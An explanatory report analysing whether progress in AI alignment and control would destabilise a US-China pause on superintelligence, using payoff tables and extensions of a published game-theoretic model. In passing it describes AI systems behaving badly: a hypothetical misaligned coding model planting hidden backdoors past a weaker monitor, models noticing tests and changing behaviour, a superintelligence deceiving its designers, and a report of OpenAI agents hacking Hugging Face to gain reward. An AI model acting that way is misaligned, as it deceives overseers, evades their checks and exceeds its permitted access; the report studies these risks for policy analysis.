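# Whether progress in AI alignment and control can destabilise a US-China race to build superintelligence

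## What a pause would restrain, and what strategic stability means

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The United States and China are the countries best placed to build it, and some analysts expect whichever succeeds first to gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on its rivals. Many researchers also worry that the builders could lose control of such a system. If both governments took that worry seriously, they might agree to hold back. If scientists in one of the two countries then found a credible way to make superintelligence safe, restraint might become easier, because a danger to everyone would have shrunk. But the discovery might also remove that country's main reason for restraint and leave the other country afraid of permanent subordination. Writers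 on this question often use the same few terms in different senses, so this section defines them first.

### Superintelligence, alignment and control

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, define superintelligence much as above. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less capable. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, define AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They think superintelligence could follow soon after AGI, since capable systems could do much of the work of designing more capable ones.

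Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage only under two conditions. Military capability would have to leap forward very quickly, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement. The new system would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons is not defenceless.

The word has also recently acquired a political sense. In September 2026 the White House said that President Trump and President Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The Chinese government's text of the same agreement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), still uses "AI". American officials who say "super intelligence" may therefore mean AI in general,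 including ordinary chatbots.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or operators intend. Rendall and colleagues give two reasons why this is hard. Developers train systems with rewards that stand in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Training also shapes what a system does while revealing little about why, so a system that behaves well in tests may behave quite differently in use. The intended goals need not be benevolent. Rendall and colleagues expect governments to demand AI that serves their own interests, and Beijing could fear a superintelligence that is perfectly aligned with Washington's goals.

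Control refers to measures that keep an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is not aligned. Suppose that a company uses a capable model to write software, and that training has left the model with a goal nobody intended: it will plant a hidden backdoor in the code whenever it can do so unnoticed. The company runs the model on machines with no internet connection. A second, weaker model checks every change, engineers inspect whatever it flags, and they can shut the first model down at any time. As long as these checks catch every backdoor, the company has the model under control, although the model is as misaligned as it ever was. Take the checks away and the harm follows. (Katzke and Futerman use "control" more broadly, so that success in giving a system the right goals counts as control too.)

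Measures of this kind depend on overseers being able to keep up with the systems they oversee. Katzke and Futerman warn that methods that work on one generation of systems may fail on a far more capable one, and that very rapid progress would leave little time to invent replacements. Rendall and colleagues compare people trying to restrain an unwilling superintelligence to small children trying to control an adult. As evidence that present AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, they cite the 2026 reports by OpenAI and by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The reports describe how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

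An incident like that is a failure of control measures. Loss of control is a much graver condition, in which humans can no longer correct or stop the system at all. Nobody knows how likely it is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 per cent or more, though such AI might not be superintelligent or succeed in gaining power. Katzke and Futerman take no position on the probability. An alignment breakthrough is a result that sharply lowers the estimated risk of losing control of very capable AI. Governments could not observe this risk directly and would have to estimate it, so two governments could reach different estimates from the same result.

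### A pause, a slowdown and a company's own delay

A pause is an agreed, mutual halt to work towards superintelligence. A slowdown only reduces the pace: both countries continue in the same direction and may still arrive. Limits on computing power, or on the use of AI to automate AI research, would produce a slowdown. Longer safety testing before each public release would not, because the laboratories would go on building more capable models in the meantime, a distinction that ChinaTalk makes in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*

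A company can also pause by itself. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, announced that it was delaying the training of its latest model (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The delay applies to pretraining, the long and expensive first stage, and lasts at least six weeks. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard of alignment and security and said that no incident had prompted it. Smaller-scale research continues, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026).

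ChinaTalk puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, so Anthropic's six-week delay equals roughly a fifth of that gap. But the delay binds only Anthropic, which can end it at any time. A pause between states would have to cover every capable developer on both sides and give each government some way to check on the other.

As of early December 2026, no US-China pause is in force. The two governments have agreed to hold talks on AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Their presidents also reached an understanding in November that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, though VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the meeting includes it. Neither step limits the development of more capable systems, so any claim about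 what would destabilise a pause is conditional on one being agreed.

### The two parts of strategic stability

Strategic stability means that no side gains by striking first and no side gains by rushing to build new weapons.

Crisis stability exists when neither side would gain from striking first, even if war seemed close. Katzke and Futerman trace the idea to a joint statement of 1990, in which the United States and the Soviet Union sought to remove the incentives for a first nuclear strike by prioritising weapons that could survive one. Missile submarines are the usual example, because a country that hides part of its nuclear force at sea can retaliate even after an attack has destroyed its airfields and missile silos. Its enemy therefore gains nothing by attacking first, and its own leaders don't need to fire early for fear of losing their weapons on the ground.

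Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find those submarines, as well as mobile missile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), because the defender can use decoys and unpredictable movements, and the attacker could never rehearse such a strike under real conditions. Fearon may well be right about the technology, but the danger could persist. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology, and Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

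Arms-race stability exists when neither side would gain from rushing to build. It was missing in the race for the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and in January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, largely because he and several of his advisers feared that Moscow would get it first. The United States tested a thermonuclear device in 1952, the Soviet Union tested a less advanced one within a year, and it is hard to argue that either country was safer afterwards. Missile defence can also weaken arms-race stability, since a shield on one side gives the other a reason to build more missiles.

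Reducing the incentive to strike first does not guarantee an end to an arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union both had missile submarines at sea in the 1960s, which made a first strike less attractive, but the world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s.

A pause on superintelligence could fail through a loss of either kind of stability. Crisis stability would break down if a government thought its rival was cheating and turned to preventive sabotage, which means damaging the rival's AI project before it yields a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman list cyberattacks and conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories among the possible means. Arms-race stability would break down if a government abandoned the pause and started building as fast as it could, without attacking anyone.

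### Two games that a pause might resemble

Whether a government would abandon a pause depends on what it expects to gain. Game theorists have two standard models for such a choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China.

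| Prisoner's dilemma | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **US races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China pauses, the United States gets 12 by racing and 10 by pausing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. The United States does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for China. So both race and each gets 1, although each would have got 10 if both had paused.

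In what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, a type of coordination game, each player prefers to cooperate if the other does.

| Coordination game | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

These payoffs are Katzke and Futerman's, except that the two outcomes in which only one state races are swapped, because their published table contradicts their own description of the game. The tables differ only in what a state gets if it races while its rival pauses. If that payoff is 12, the only Nash equilibrium (an outcome that neither player can improve on by changing course alone) is that both states race. If it is 2, there are two equilibria, a mutual pause and a race, and both players prefer the pause.

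Whether verification can secure restraint depends on which payoff table is right. In a prisoner's dilemma, proof that China is keeping its word does not restrain the United States, because racing while China has stopped gives the United States its highest payoff. Only penalties heavy enough to change the payoffs would help. In a coordination game, reliable information may be enough. Wagman (2026) relies on this logic in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* when she argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

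Whether the United States should pause depends on the probability, *p*, that it assigns to China pausing. Under the second table, pausing is worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Pausing is therefore the better choice whenever *p* exceeds one ninth, which is a low threshold. If the lone racer's payoff rises from 2 to 9, the game is still a coordination game, because 10 is still more than 9. But racing is now worth 1 + 8*p*, so the United States should pause only if it thinks China is more likely than not to do the same. Katzke and Futerman are correct that their analysis holds even when states only mildly prefer mutual restraint, but when the preference is mild, modest suspicion that the other side will race is enough to undo a pause.

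Katzke and Futerman's case for treating the race as a coordination game depends on how dangerous they think racing is. They think a state that races risks war with its rival, loss of control over its own system and the collapse of its own political institutions, so they assign a low payoff to racing while the other state holds back. A reader who thinks these dangers are exaggerated would assign a higher payoff, which may make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

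### Shared danger and one-sided danger

Two dangers largely determine the values in these tables, and they threaten different people. The first, loss of control, threatens everyone. Rendall and colleagues observe that a superintelligence that had escaped its operators could spread copies of itself through the internet, and it would have no reason to stop at the border of the country that built it. This danger therefore lowers the value of every outcome in which either state races, for both states, even if one of them has kept the pause.

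Domination requires that the builder keep control of its system. It harms the laggard, the state that is behind, and benefits the leader, or at least the leader's government. (Katzke and Futerman doubt that ordinary citizens of the winning country would be safe, because the few people in charge of a superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over them.) The prospect of domination raises the payoff for racing alone and lowers the payoff for pausing alone, which pushes both governments towards a race. For a state that pauses while its rival races, the two dangers add up, because the rival's system may either escape control or do as the rival wishes.

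Which fear prevails depends on how likely a government thinks each outcome is and how it ranks the two. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. If that government regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction, it will build. The physicist Arthur Compton, considering whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, thought slavery under the Nazis preferable to any chance of ending mankind. The slogan "Better dead than Red", which Rendall and colleagues cite from an earlier strategy paper, expressed the opposite ranking. Officials who hold that view could accept a considerable risk of losing control to avoid coming second.

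## The case that an alignment breakthrough would weaken a pause

Even officials who dread coming second would presumably stop at some level of risk. An alignment breakthrough would lower the risk of losing control and leave that dread as it was. The argument that this would weaken a pause has five premises, in which "the owner" is the government that has the breakthrough:

1. Each government keeps the pause partly because it fears losing control of superintelligence.
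2. A breakthrough reduces that fear in the owner.
3. The owner now finds racing worth the risk that remains.
4. The rival foresees this, and expects the owner to use a safely built superintelligence to dominate it.
5. The rival therefore trusts the pause less, even if the owner has kept every promise.

*xarkn's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, comes closest to stating the full argument. It argues that the shared risk of extinction is the main restraint on racing, and that solving alignment before securing cooperation would remove it. Solving alignment would also create a new problem, on this view, because a superintelligence that does exactly what its operator wants is a weapon for whoever builds it first. The post is only a few paragraphs long and does not work through how the rival would reason, so premises 4 and 5 need support from other writers.

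The summary of *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, or both have it. It lists loss of control as one of five ways AGI could shift the balance of power. It has no separate phase for when a country knows how to align superintelligence but has not yet built it, although that is when a pause would come under strain.

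### Restraint with a condition attached

Calls for restraint are often conditional on the danger. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), two of whom are affiliated with the institute, take this statement as a starting point in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* They also cite the institute's polling, in which 64 per cent of Americans thought that superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) similarly advises a hypothetical US government project to keep assessing whether it is on course to control systems more intelligent than people, and to keep the option of turning back if it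 is not. An alignment breakthrough is the kind of evidence that would satisfy such conditions.

Roussel and colleagues reach a similar result with game theory. In their model, a pause serves a state's own interest once the expected cost of losing control is high enough relative to the gains from winning. They conclude that a moratorium is more plausible than its critics believe, because alarm about AI has been growing. Presumably, a pause could stop being rational if that alarm faded. They leave for future work the case where the two governments disagree about the cost of losing control. A one-sided breakthrough would create a similar disagreement.

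A pause that gives researchers time to work on alignment could therefore lead to the discovery that ends it. This need not be a failure, since both governments could agree that the danger had passed and lift the pause together. It becomes a problem if only one of them believes the danger has passed.

In the forum dialogue *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a participant known as antra doubts that a pause could end in an orderly way. Antra thinks politics would make a pause almost impossible to lift, rational participants would foresee this, and the reward for defecting would be enormous. Antra gives no support for the claim about politics. If it is correct, though, a government with a breakthrough has little reason to wait for permission that will almost certainly never come.

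### A changed estimate and a fear of permanent disadvantage

The five premises combine two causes: the owner changes its estimate of the risk of losing control, and the rival fears falling permanently behind. Either could weaken a pause on its own.

A commenter on *We're all in this together*, another LessWrong discussion, uses a table to show how a government's estimate of the risk affects its incentive to secretly break a worldwide ban that everyone else observes. If nobody can contain advanced AI, cheating means that the AI decides humanity's fate, so a government that wants to survive keeps the ban. If AI is easy to contain, the cheat "takes the planet". The cheat also takes the planet in an intermediate case, where AI sometimes escapes and kills many people but humans win every time. If the commenter is right, a breakthrough could break a pause without making superintelligence safe,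 as long as it made the escapes survivable. The table is crude, since it assumes that a nuclear-armed rival would let itself be taken over, but it shows why a government's view of the technical problem matters so much to its choice.

An alignment breakthrough can weaken a pause even if neither country fears domination by the other. Suppose both countries had nuclear arsenals that no AI could defeat, so neither could dominate the other. The country with the breakthrough might still want superintelligence for medicine and economic growth. If only the fear of losing control of superintelligence had held it back, it would now leave the pause.

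Nor does the rival's fear depend on any change in the owner's estimate. Suppose that an American laboratory announces a breakthrough which officials in Washington privately consider worthless. They have no more wish to race than before. If officials in Beijing believe the announcement, however, they will expect the United States to race and will start to plan accordingly. (Whether a rival would believe such an announcement is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

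How strongly the rival reacts depends on what it thinks the winner would gain. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, asserts in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the expectation of an overwhelming and enduring advantage would drive an all-out race. According to *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, people will probably recognise when AI became decisive only in hindsight, so a state that faces permanent subordination has reason to act early. It might even consider military action, which the later discussion of sabotage covers.

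When both causes are present, each can make the other worse. An owner that had no intention of leaving the pause may notice that its rival is growing nervous. It may then expect the rival to leave or attack, which would give it a reason to move first that it didn't have at the time of the discovery.

### Who has the breakthrough

The consequences also depend on which government has the breakthrough and on who knows about it.

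If the leader has the alignment breakthrough, it has both a better chance of winning than the laggard and a lower risk in trying. The laggard can see this, but it may not respond by racing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. In the model, a laggard with limited capability or only a moderate rivalry with the leader holds off unless it catches up. A distant laggard might prefer to steal the alignment method. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, and Beijing could reasonably make the same plan against the United States. Such theft would strain a pause even if the thief wanted only safety, because it would look like preparation for a race.

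A breakthrough by the laggard is more awkward, because the leader could still build superintelligence sooner but only the laggard could build it safely. If the laggard broke the pause and the leader kept it, the leader's present lead of a few months would soon disappear. Roussel and colleagues describe a similar outcome, which they call Subversion, in which the leader holds back for fear of catastrophe while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Their model doesn't cover a breakthrough on one side, since it assumes both states face the same danger when they race, but greater safety for the laggard alone would presumably make Subversion more likely. The leader would then have to either lose its lead or race without a safe method. This may be the most dangerous of the four cases, because the leader would be under the greatest pressure to hurry and also the most likely to lose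 control of what it builds.

If both governments have the breakthrough, fear of losing control does little to hold either back, and whichever builds faster can expect to win. In terms of the payoff tables above, the value of racing alone rises for both, which may turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of victory, and a race for superintelligence could be an extreme example of such a race.

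If an alignment breakthrough removed the fear that sustained a pause, the two governments might sustain it with a bargain instead. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) studied a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can enforce itself because each side gains by keeping it. But when the rewards of pre-eminence are high, it works only if the gap between the two states falls within certain limits. Governments that expect superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage would consider those rewards very high.

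If one side makes a breakthrough in secret, its rival has nothing definite to react to. At first the danger comes only from the side with the breakthrough, which can keep building in private while appearing to observe the pause. According to antra, AI differs from other technologies that governments regulate because it is useful even to someone who conceals it, whereas weapons of mass destruction are of little use until others know about them. Secrecy can also damage a pause when nobody has made a breakthrough, because each government knows that the other could be hiding one and may decide to insure itself against that possibility.

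More openness would not necessarily solve this. According to Emery-Xu's summary of the model, states that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drastically reduce safety to win. In the model, public information is less risky overall except when the race is highly decisive, and many people who worry about superintelligence believe that a race to build it would be. But the finding concerns knowledge of capabilities, and news of a safety method might have a different effect, especially if its owner offered to share it.

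### Progress in control

An alignment breakthrough might be a training method that reliably gives AI systems the goals their developers intend, or a way to inspect a system's goals before anyone uses it. If it kept working as systems became more capable, developers would have no technical reason to stop at any particular level of capability. But progress in control usually permits only a limited rise in capability, since the overseers still have to keep up with the systems.

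The commenter who drew up the table later proposed thinking about this limit by comparing the strongest AI model that a developer can contain with the strongest that anyone could build. If the uncontained model is only twice as useful for a given amount of resources, the commenter thinks governments should build as fast as possible, since contained models could help defeat any that escaped. If it is a thousand times as useful, the commenter thinks they should not build at all. Nobody knows the true ratio, but the commenter imagines officials who think it 90 per cent likely to be two and 10 per cent likely to be a thousand. Building would then carry close to a one-in-ten chance of ruin for humanity, but officials who mainly fear a rival could still decide to build.

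A breakthrough in control would therefore strain a pause differently. Its owner would have reason to seek a somewhat higher limit on capability, or to gradually exceed the existing one, but not to build superintelligence. The rival could tolerate this if the new limit stayed below the level at which AI brings a decisive advantage. But neither government would know where that level was, and a series of small increases could take both to a point they would have refused to reach in one step. If the limit did rise far enough, the rival would have as much to fear from a controlled system as from an aligned one, because either would obey the owner.

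Alignment research may also make AI more powerful. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much of it speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities, and that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, whether or not it escapes control. A developer that can make a system do what its users want has a more useful product and more reason to build the next one. A single discovery could therefore both reduce the fear of losing control and bring superintelligence closer. The rival would then have less time to respond, and so more reason to act early.

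### Complacency

The argument so far assumes that the owner judges its breakthrough correctly. Rendall and colleagues raise the possibility that apparent success in aligning AGI could make governments, companies and the public complacent. They compare this with nuclear deterrence. Because there has been no nuclear war so far, states behave as if deterrence will always succeed, although statistically it is almost certain to fail in the long run. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one war in a century would be about 63 per cent. Yet the chance of getting through any given 30 years without one would be 74 per cent, and a generation that had done so might easily conclude that the danger was over.

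A few years of good behaviour by AI systems could be just as misleading. Rendall and colleagues note that today's most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour in response. A superintelligence with goals of its own would have good reason to deceive its designers. Even an aligned system might not stay aligned if it had to compete with powerful misaligned ones. A government that wrongly believed alignment had succeeded could abandon the pause while the danger was as great as ever. That is worse than anything in the five premises, where the owner leaves the pause because the danger to itself has actually fallen.

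However, the nuclear comparison suggests that complacency would lead to neglect more than to a sudden race. A complacent government might let inspections lapse or cut spending on safety research long before it decided to race. Complacency can also reduce tension, since a government that has stopped worrying about AI may also have stopped worrying about its rival's AI. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it.

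### The premises most open to attack

Premise 4 requires the rival to expect that the winner would gain lasting dominance over it, but many analysts doubt that the winner could. CNAS argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to find valuable uses for the technology that were cheaper than the alternatives. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* goes further, arguing that neither side is likely to gain a lead large enough for hegemony, since that would take a breakthrough that the leader could keep to itself. Yet a government that finds these objections mostly convincing may still be unwilling to risk permanent subordination.

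The owner could also try to remove the threat. *Aligned to whom?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions a proposal to align superintelligence with what all humankind would want on reflection, partly so that nobody gains by finishing first. A rival that believed the owner had done this would have much less to fear. But it would have to take the owner's word about the goals of a system it could not inspect, and the owner's government might not want to give up the advantage of finishing first.

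The weakness of premise 3 is that a lower risk of losing control leaves the other dangers in place. Racing could still provoke a war. xarkn also asks who exactly would be in control if "my country controls superintelligence". Almost nobody in a government would personally wield that power, so most officials have a selfish reason to prefer that no single person or state has it. This may well make ministers and generals hesitate, but the few who would hold the power are also likely to have the most say in whether to build superintelligence.

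Premise 1 is the most exposed to challenge because the rest of the argument depends on it. According to CNAS, AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, and may never be. A government that held back because superintelligence seemed distant or too expensive would not change course just because scientists had made it safer.

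## How lower risk changes the choice to pause, worked in numbers

Suppose both governments do hold back because they fear losing control. The argument then depends on premise 3, that a breakthrough makes racing worth the remaining risk. Roussel and colleagues, whose model supplied the outcome called Subversion, offer a way to test this with numbers. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and nobody can measure its main quantities. The figures below can show whether a breakthrough pushes a government towards racing or pausing, and roughly how strongly, but they cannot predict what Washington or Beijing would do.

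### A model of two states

Two states each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. The race ends when one of them builds it. Each state faces three possible results: it wins safely, its rival wins safely, or the winner loses control and both suffer. Five quantities determine which choice is better for a state.

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research progress and wealth. It is zero at parity.
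- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1 and a state that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, so the loser gets nothing when *W* is 1.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, is what both states suffer if the winner loses control. The unit is the value of a safe win.
- Uncertainty, σ, determines how easily luck can overturn a lead. When it is close to zero, the more capable state almost always wins.
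- The safety level, *s*, is the chance that the winner keeps control of what it builds. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races.

Racing therefore carries a 15 per cent risk of losing control. Roussel and colleagues chose that figure after reviewing surveys of AI researchers, including data in which 38 to 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale. The surveys would also be compatible with a figure of 10 or 20 per cent.

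*C* is the hardest quantity to picture. It determines how much risk a state should accept if it will otherwise certainly lose the race and get nothing. If *C* is 5, the state should gamble on a system it might lose control of as long as the chance of that is below one in six. If *C* is 3, the limit is one in four. An official who thinks foreign domination is no better than extinction has a *C* of zero and should take any gamble that offers some chance of winning.

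A state that races gains speed by skipping safety checks. In the model, this speed advantage is *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ, which is 1.5 when *s* is 0.85 and σ is 0.1. If two equally capable states make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᴮ), which is 82 per cent.

The remaining 18 per cent arises because a state that pauses can still win. Roussel and colleagues treat a pause as a temporary halt that maximises safety, after which somebody still builds superintelligence. Their pause is closer to extremely careful development than to an agreed, open-ended halt, and some of the results below depend on this.

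A state's expected payoff, where *s*′ is its rival's safety level, is

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*s*′(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*′)*C*].

Suppose two states are equally capable, with *W* at 1, σ at 0.1 and *C* at 5. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, so each expects 0.50. A state that breaks the pause raises its chance of winning to 0.82, but the win is then worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 5, or 0.10, so it expects 0.08, which is less than it would get by pausing. If its rival is racing, the state expects −0.43 from pausing and −0.33 from racing, so it does better to race too.

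### Two thresholds and four worlds

Roussel and colleagues derive the values of *C* at which a state changes its choice. If *L* is the chance that the state loses when both sides do the same thing, the two thresholds are:

- to keep a pause that the rival is keeping, *C* must be at least [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e⁻ᴮ) × *L* − 1
- to pause even though the rival is racing, *C* must be at least [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (eᴮ − 1) × *L* − 1

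For the two equal states, the first threshold is 1.59 and the second is 8.86. A *C* of 5 lies between these thresholds, in the world that Roussel and colleagues call Trust and Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. In this world, a mutual pause and a race are both stable. With these payoffs, a state should pause if it thinks the other is more than 20 per cent likely to pause.

If *C* is above both thresholds, each state pauses whatever the other does, and the two are in Safe Harmony. If *C* is below both, they are in Preemption, where each state races whatever the other does. (The prisoner's dilemma is one version of Preemption.)

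Subversion arises only when one state is well ahead. Suppose that the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both paused, and that *C* is 3. The leader's second threshold is only 1.35, because it has little to gain from racing. This is below *C*, so the leader pauses even if the laggard races. The laggard's first threshold is 3.56, because it has little chance of winning unless it races. This is above *C*, so the laggard races even if the leader pauses.

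A smaller winner's advantage lowers all these thresholds. So does greater uncertainty, because a state has less reason to cut corners when doing so may not decide the race. If σ doubles to 0.2, the thresholds at parity fall from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.76 and 2.16, and at a *C* of 5 both states pause without needing to trust each other. A conclusion drawn from one set of values may therefore not hold for another.

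### When both states have the breakthrough

Roussel and colleagues did not model an alignment breakthrough, so the calculations from here on are our own extensions of their formulas. We keep the two states equal, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, and assume that a breakthrough cuts the risk from racing from 15 to 3 per cent for both, which raises *s* from 0.85 to 0.97.

The result depends on how the speed advantage, *B*, changes. Under the paper's rule, *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ, it falls from 1.5 to 0.3. If racing instead becomes safer without becoming slower, *B* stays at 1.5.

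| Risk of racing | Speed advantage *B* | *C* needed to keep a mutual pause | *C* needed to pause against a racing rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (before) | 1.5 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 3% (paper's rule) | 0.3 | 3.32 | 4.66 |
| 3% (speed unchanged) | 1.5 | 11.95 | 55.29 |

Under the paper's rule, the breakthrough makes the pause more stable for governments that greatly fear loss of control. At a *C* of 5, both thresholds are now below *C*, so the states move from Trust to Safe Harmony. A state that raced alone would expect 0.47, still less than the 0.50 it gets from the pause. If its rival raced, it would very slightly prefer to keep pausing.

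At a *C* of 3, the same breakthrough ends the pause. It raises both thresholds above 3, which moves both states from Trust to Preemption. Racing alone then yields 0.51 and pausing yields 0.50, so even a small penalty for breaking the agreement would preserve the pause.

If the speed advantage stays at 1.5, the pause collapses even at a *C* of 5. A state that races alone expects 0.67, well above the 0.50 it gets if both pause. If both race, each gets 0.34, and a state that pauses while the other races gets 0.06. These are the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so a breakthrough that both states have can turn a coordination game into one. A small penalty could no longer cancel the incentive to defect.

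### Does a safer race have to be slower?

The paper's rule makes sense for its intended purpose. In Roussel and colleagues' model, *s* measures how many precautions a state takes, and more precautions slow its progress. An alignment breakthrough is a different kind of change from taking more precautions, as an older model helps to explain.

Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, ask whether breakthroughs in AI safety always lead to safer AI systems. Their model uses a curve that shows the highest safety available at each level of performance. A developer can move along the curve and gain safety by giving up performance. According to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, a breakthrough shifts the curve itself, so that a system with the same performance is safer than before.

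Under the rule *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ, a state can become safer only by giving up speed, which is the first kind of change. As the risk approaches zero, both thresholds approach 4, and the rule oddly implies that a race with no risk would be no faster than a pause. Keeping *B* at 1.5 represents the second kind of change, in which the state races as fast as before but loses control less often.

Reality could lie between the two. At a *C* of 5, the pause holds if the breakthrough leaves a racing state with less than about 30 per cent of its old speed advantage. The paper's rule leaves it with 20 per cent, so even here the pause holds only by a small margin.

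A safety method may well be expensive. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* describes a model in which money spent on safety can't be spent on performance, and in which safety may cost more as systems become more powerful. An alignment method that used enormous amounts of computing power could therefore cancel most of what its owner gained by racing. But a state that broke a real pause would gain speed mainly because it was working while its rival was not, and an alignment method would do little to reduce that advantage. For the pause discussed here, it is probably better to assume that the speed advantage is unchanged, and under that assumption the pause fails.

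Lowering the stakes could still preserve the pause. With the speed advantage at 1.5 and *C* at 5, both states would keep pausing after the breakthrough if *W* fell below 0.46. The loser would then have to receive more than half of what the winner got, which is a lot to ask of a winner that no longer needs anyone's consent.

### When only one state has the breakthrough

Now suppose only one state, the owner, cuts its risk to 3 per cent, while its rival's stays at 15 per cent. *C* is 5, and racing gives either state the earlier speed advantage of 1.5. In each cell below, the first number is the owner's payoff and the second is the rival's.

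| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.43, 0.08 |
| **Owner races** | 0.67, 0.06 | 0.04, −0.03 |

The owner does better by racing whatever the rival does. The rival, which still has only the dangerous way to build superintelligence, does better by pausing whatever the owner does. The one stable outcome is that the owner races and the rival watches. (Under the paper's rule for speed, the owner would expect 0.47 from breaking the pause and would keep it.)

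The rival's payoff falls from 0.50 to 0.06. About 0.32 of that loss comes from its smaller chance of winning, and about 0.12 comes from the risk that the owner loses control despite the breakthrough. The rival therefore has more to fear from the owner's success than from the owner's failure, as premise 4 requires. The breakthrough makes betrayal far more likely, because the owner had no reason to betray the rival before it. It also makes betrayal less harmful to the rival, whose payoff if betrayed before the breakthrough would have been −0.43.

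The rival would therefore accept some loss to prevent it. Suppose sabotage restores the pause if it works and changes nothing if it fails. An attempt is then worth up to 0.44 times its chance of success. If that chance is one half, the rival would accept a loss of up to 0.22 to make the attempt, which is more than a fifth of the value of winning the race safely.

If a war would be as bad for the rival as losing control, even sabotage that was certain to work would not be worth attempting if it carried more than an 8 per cent chance of war. The later discussion of domination covers whether governments could carry out such sabotage and would dare to.

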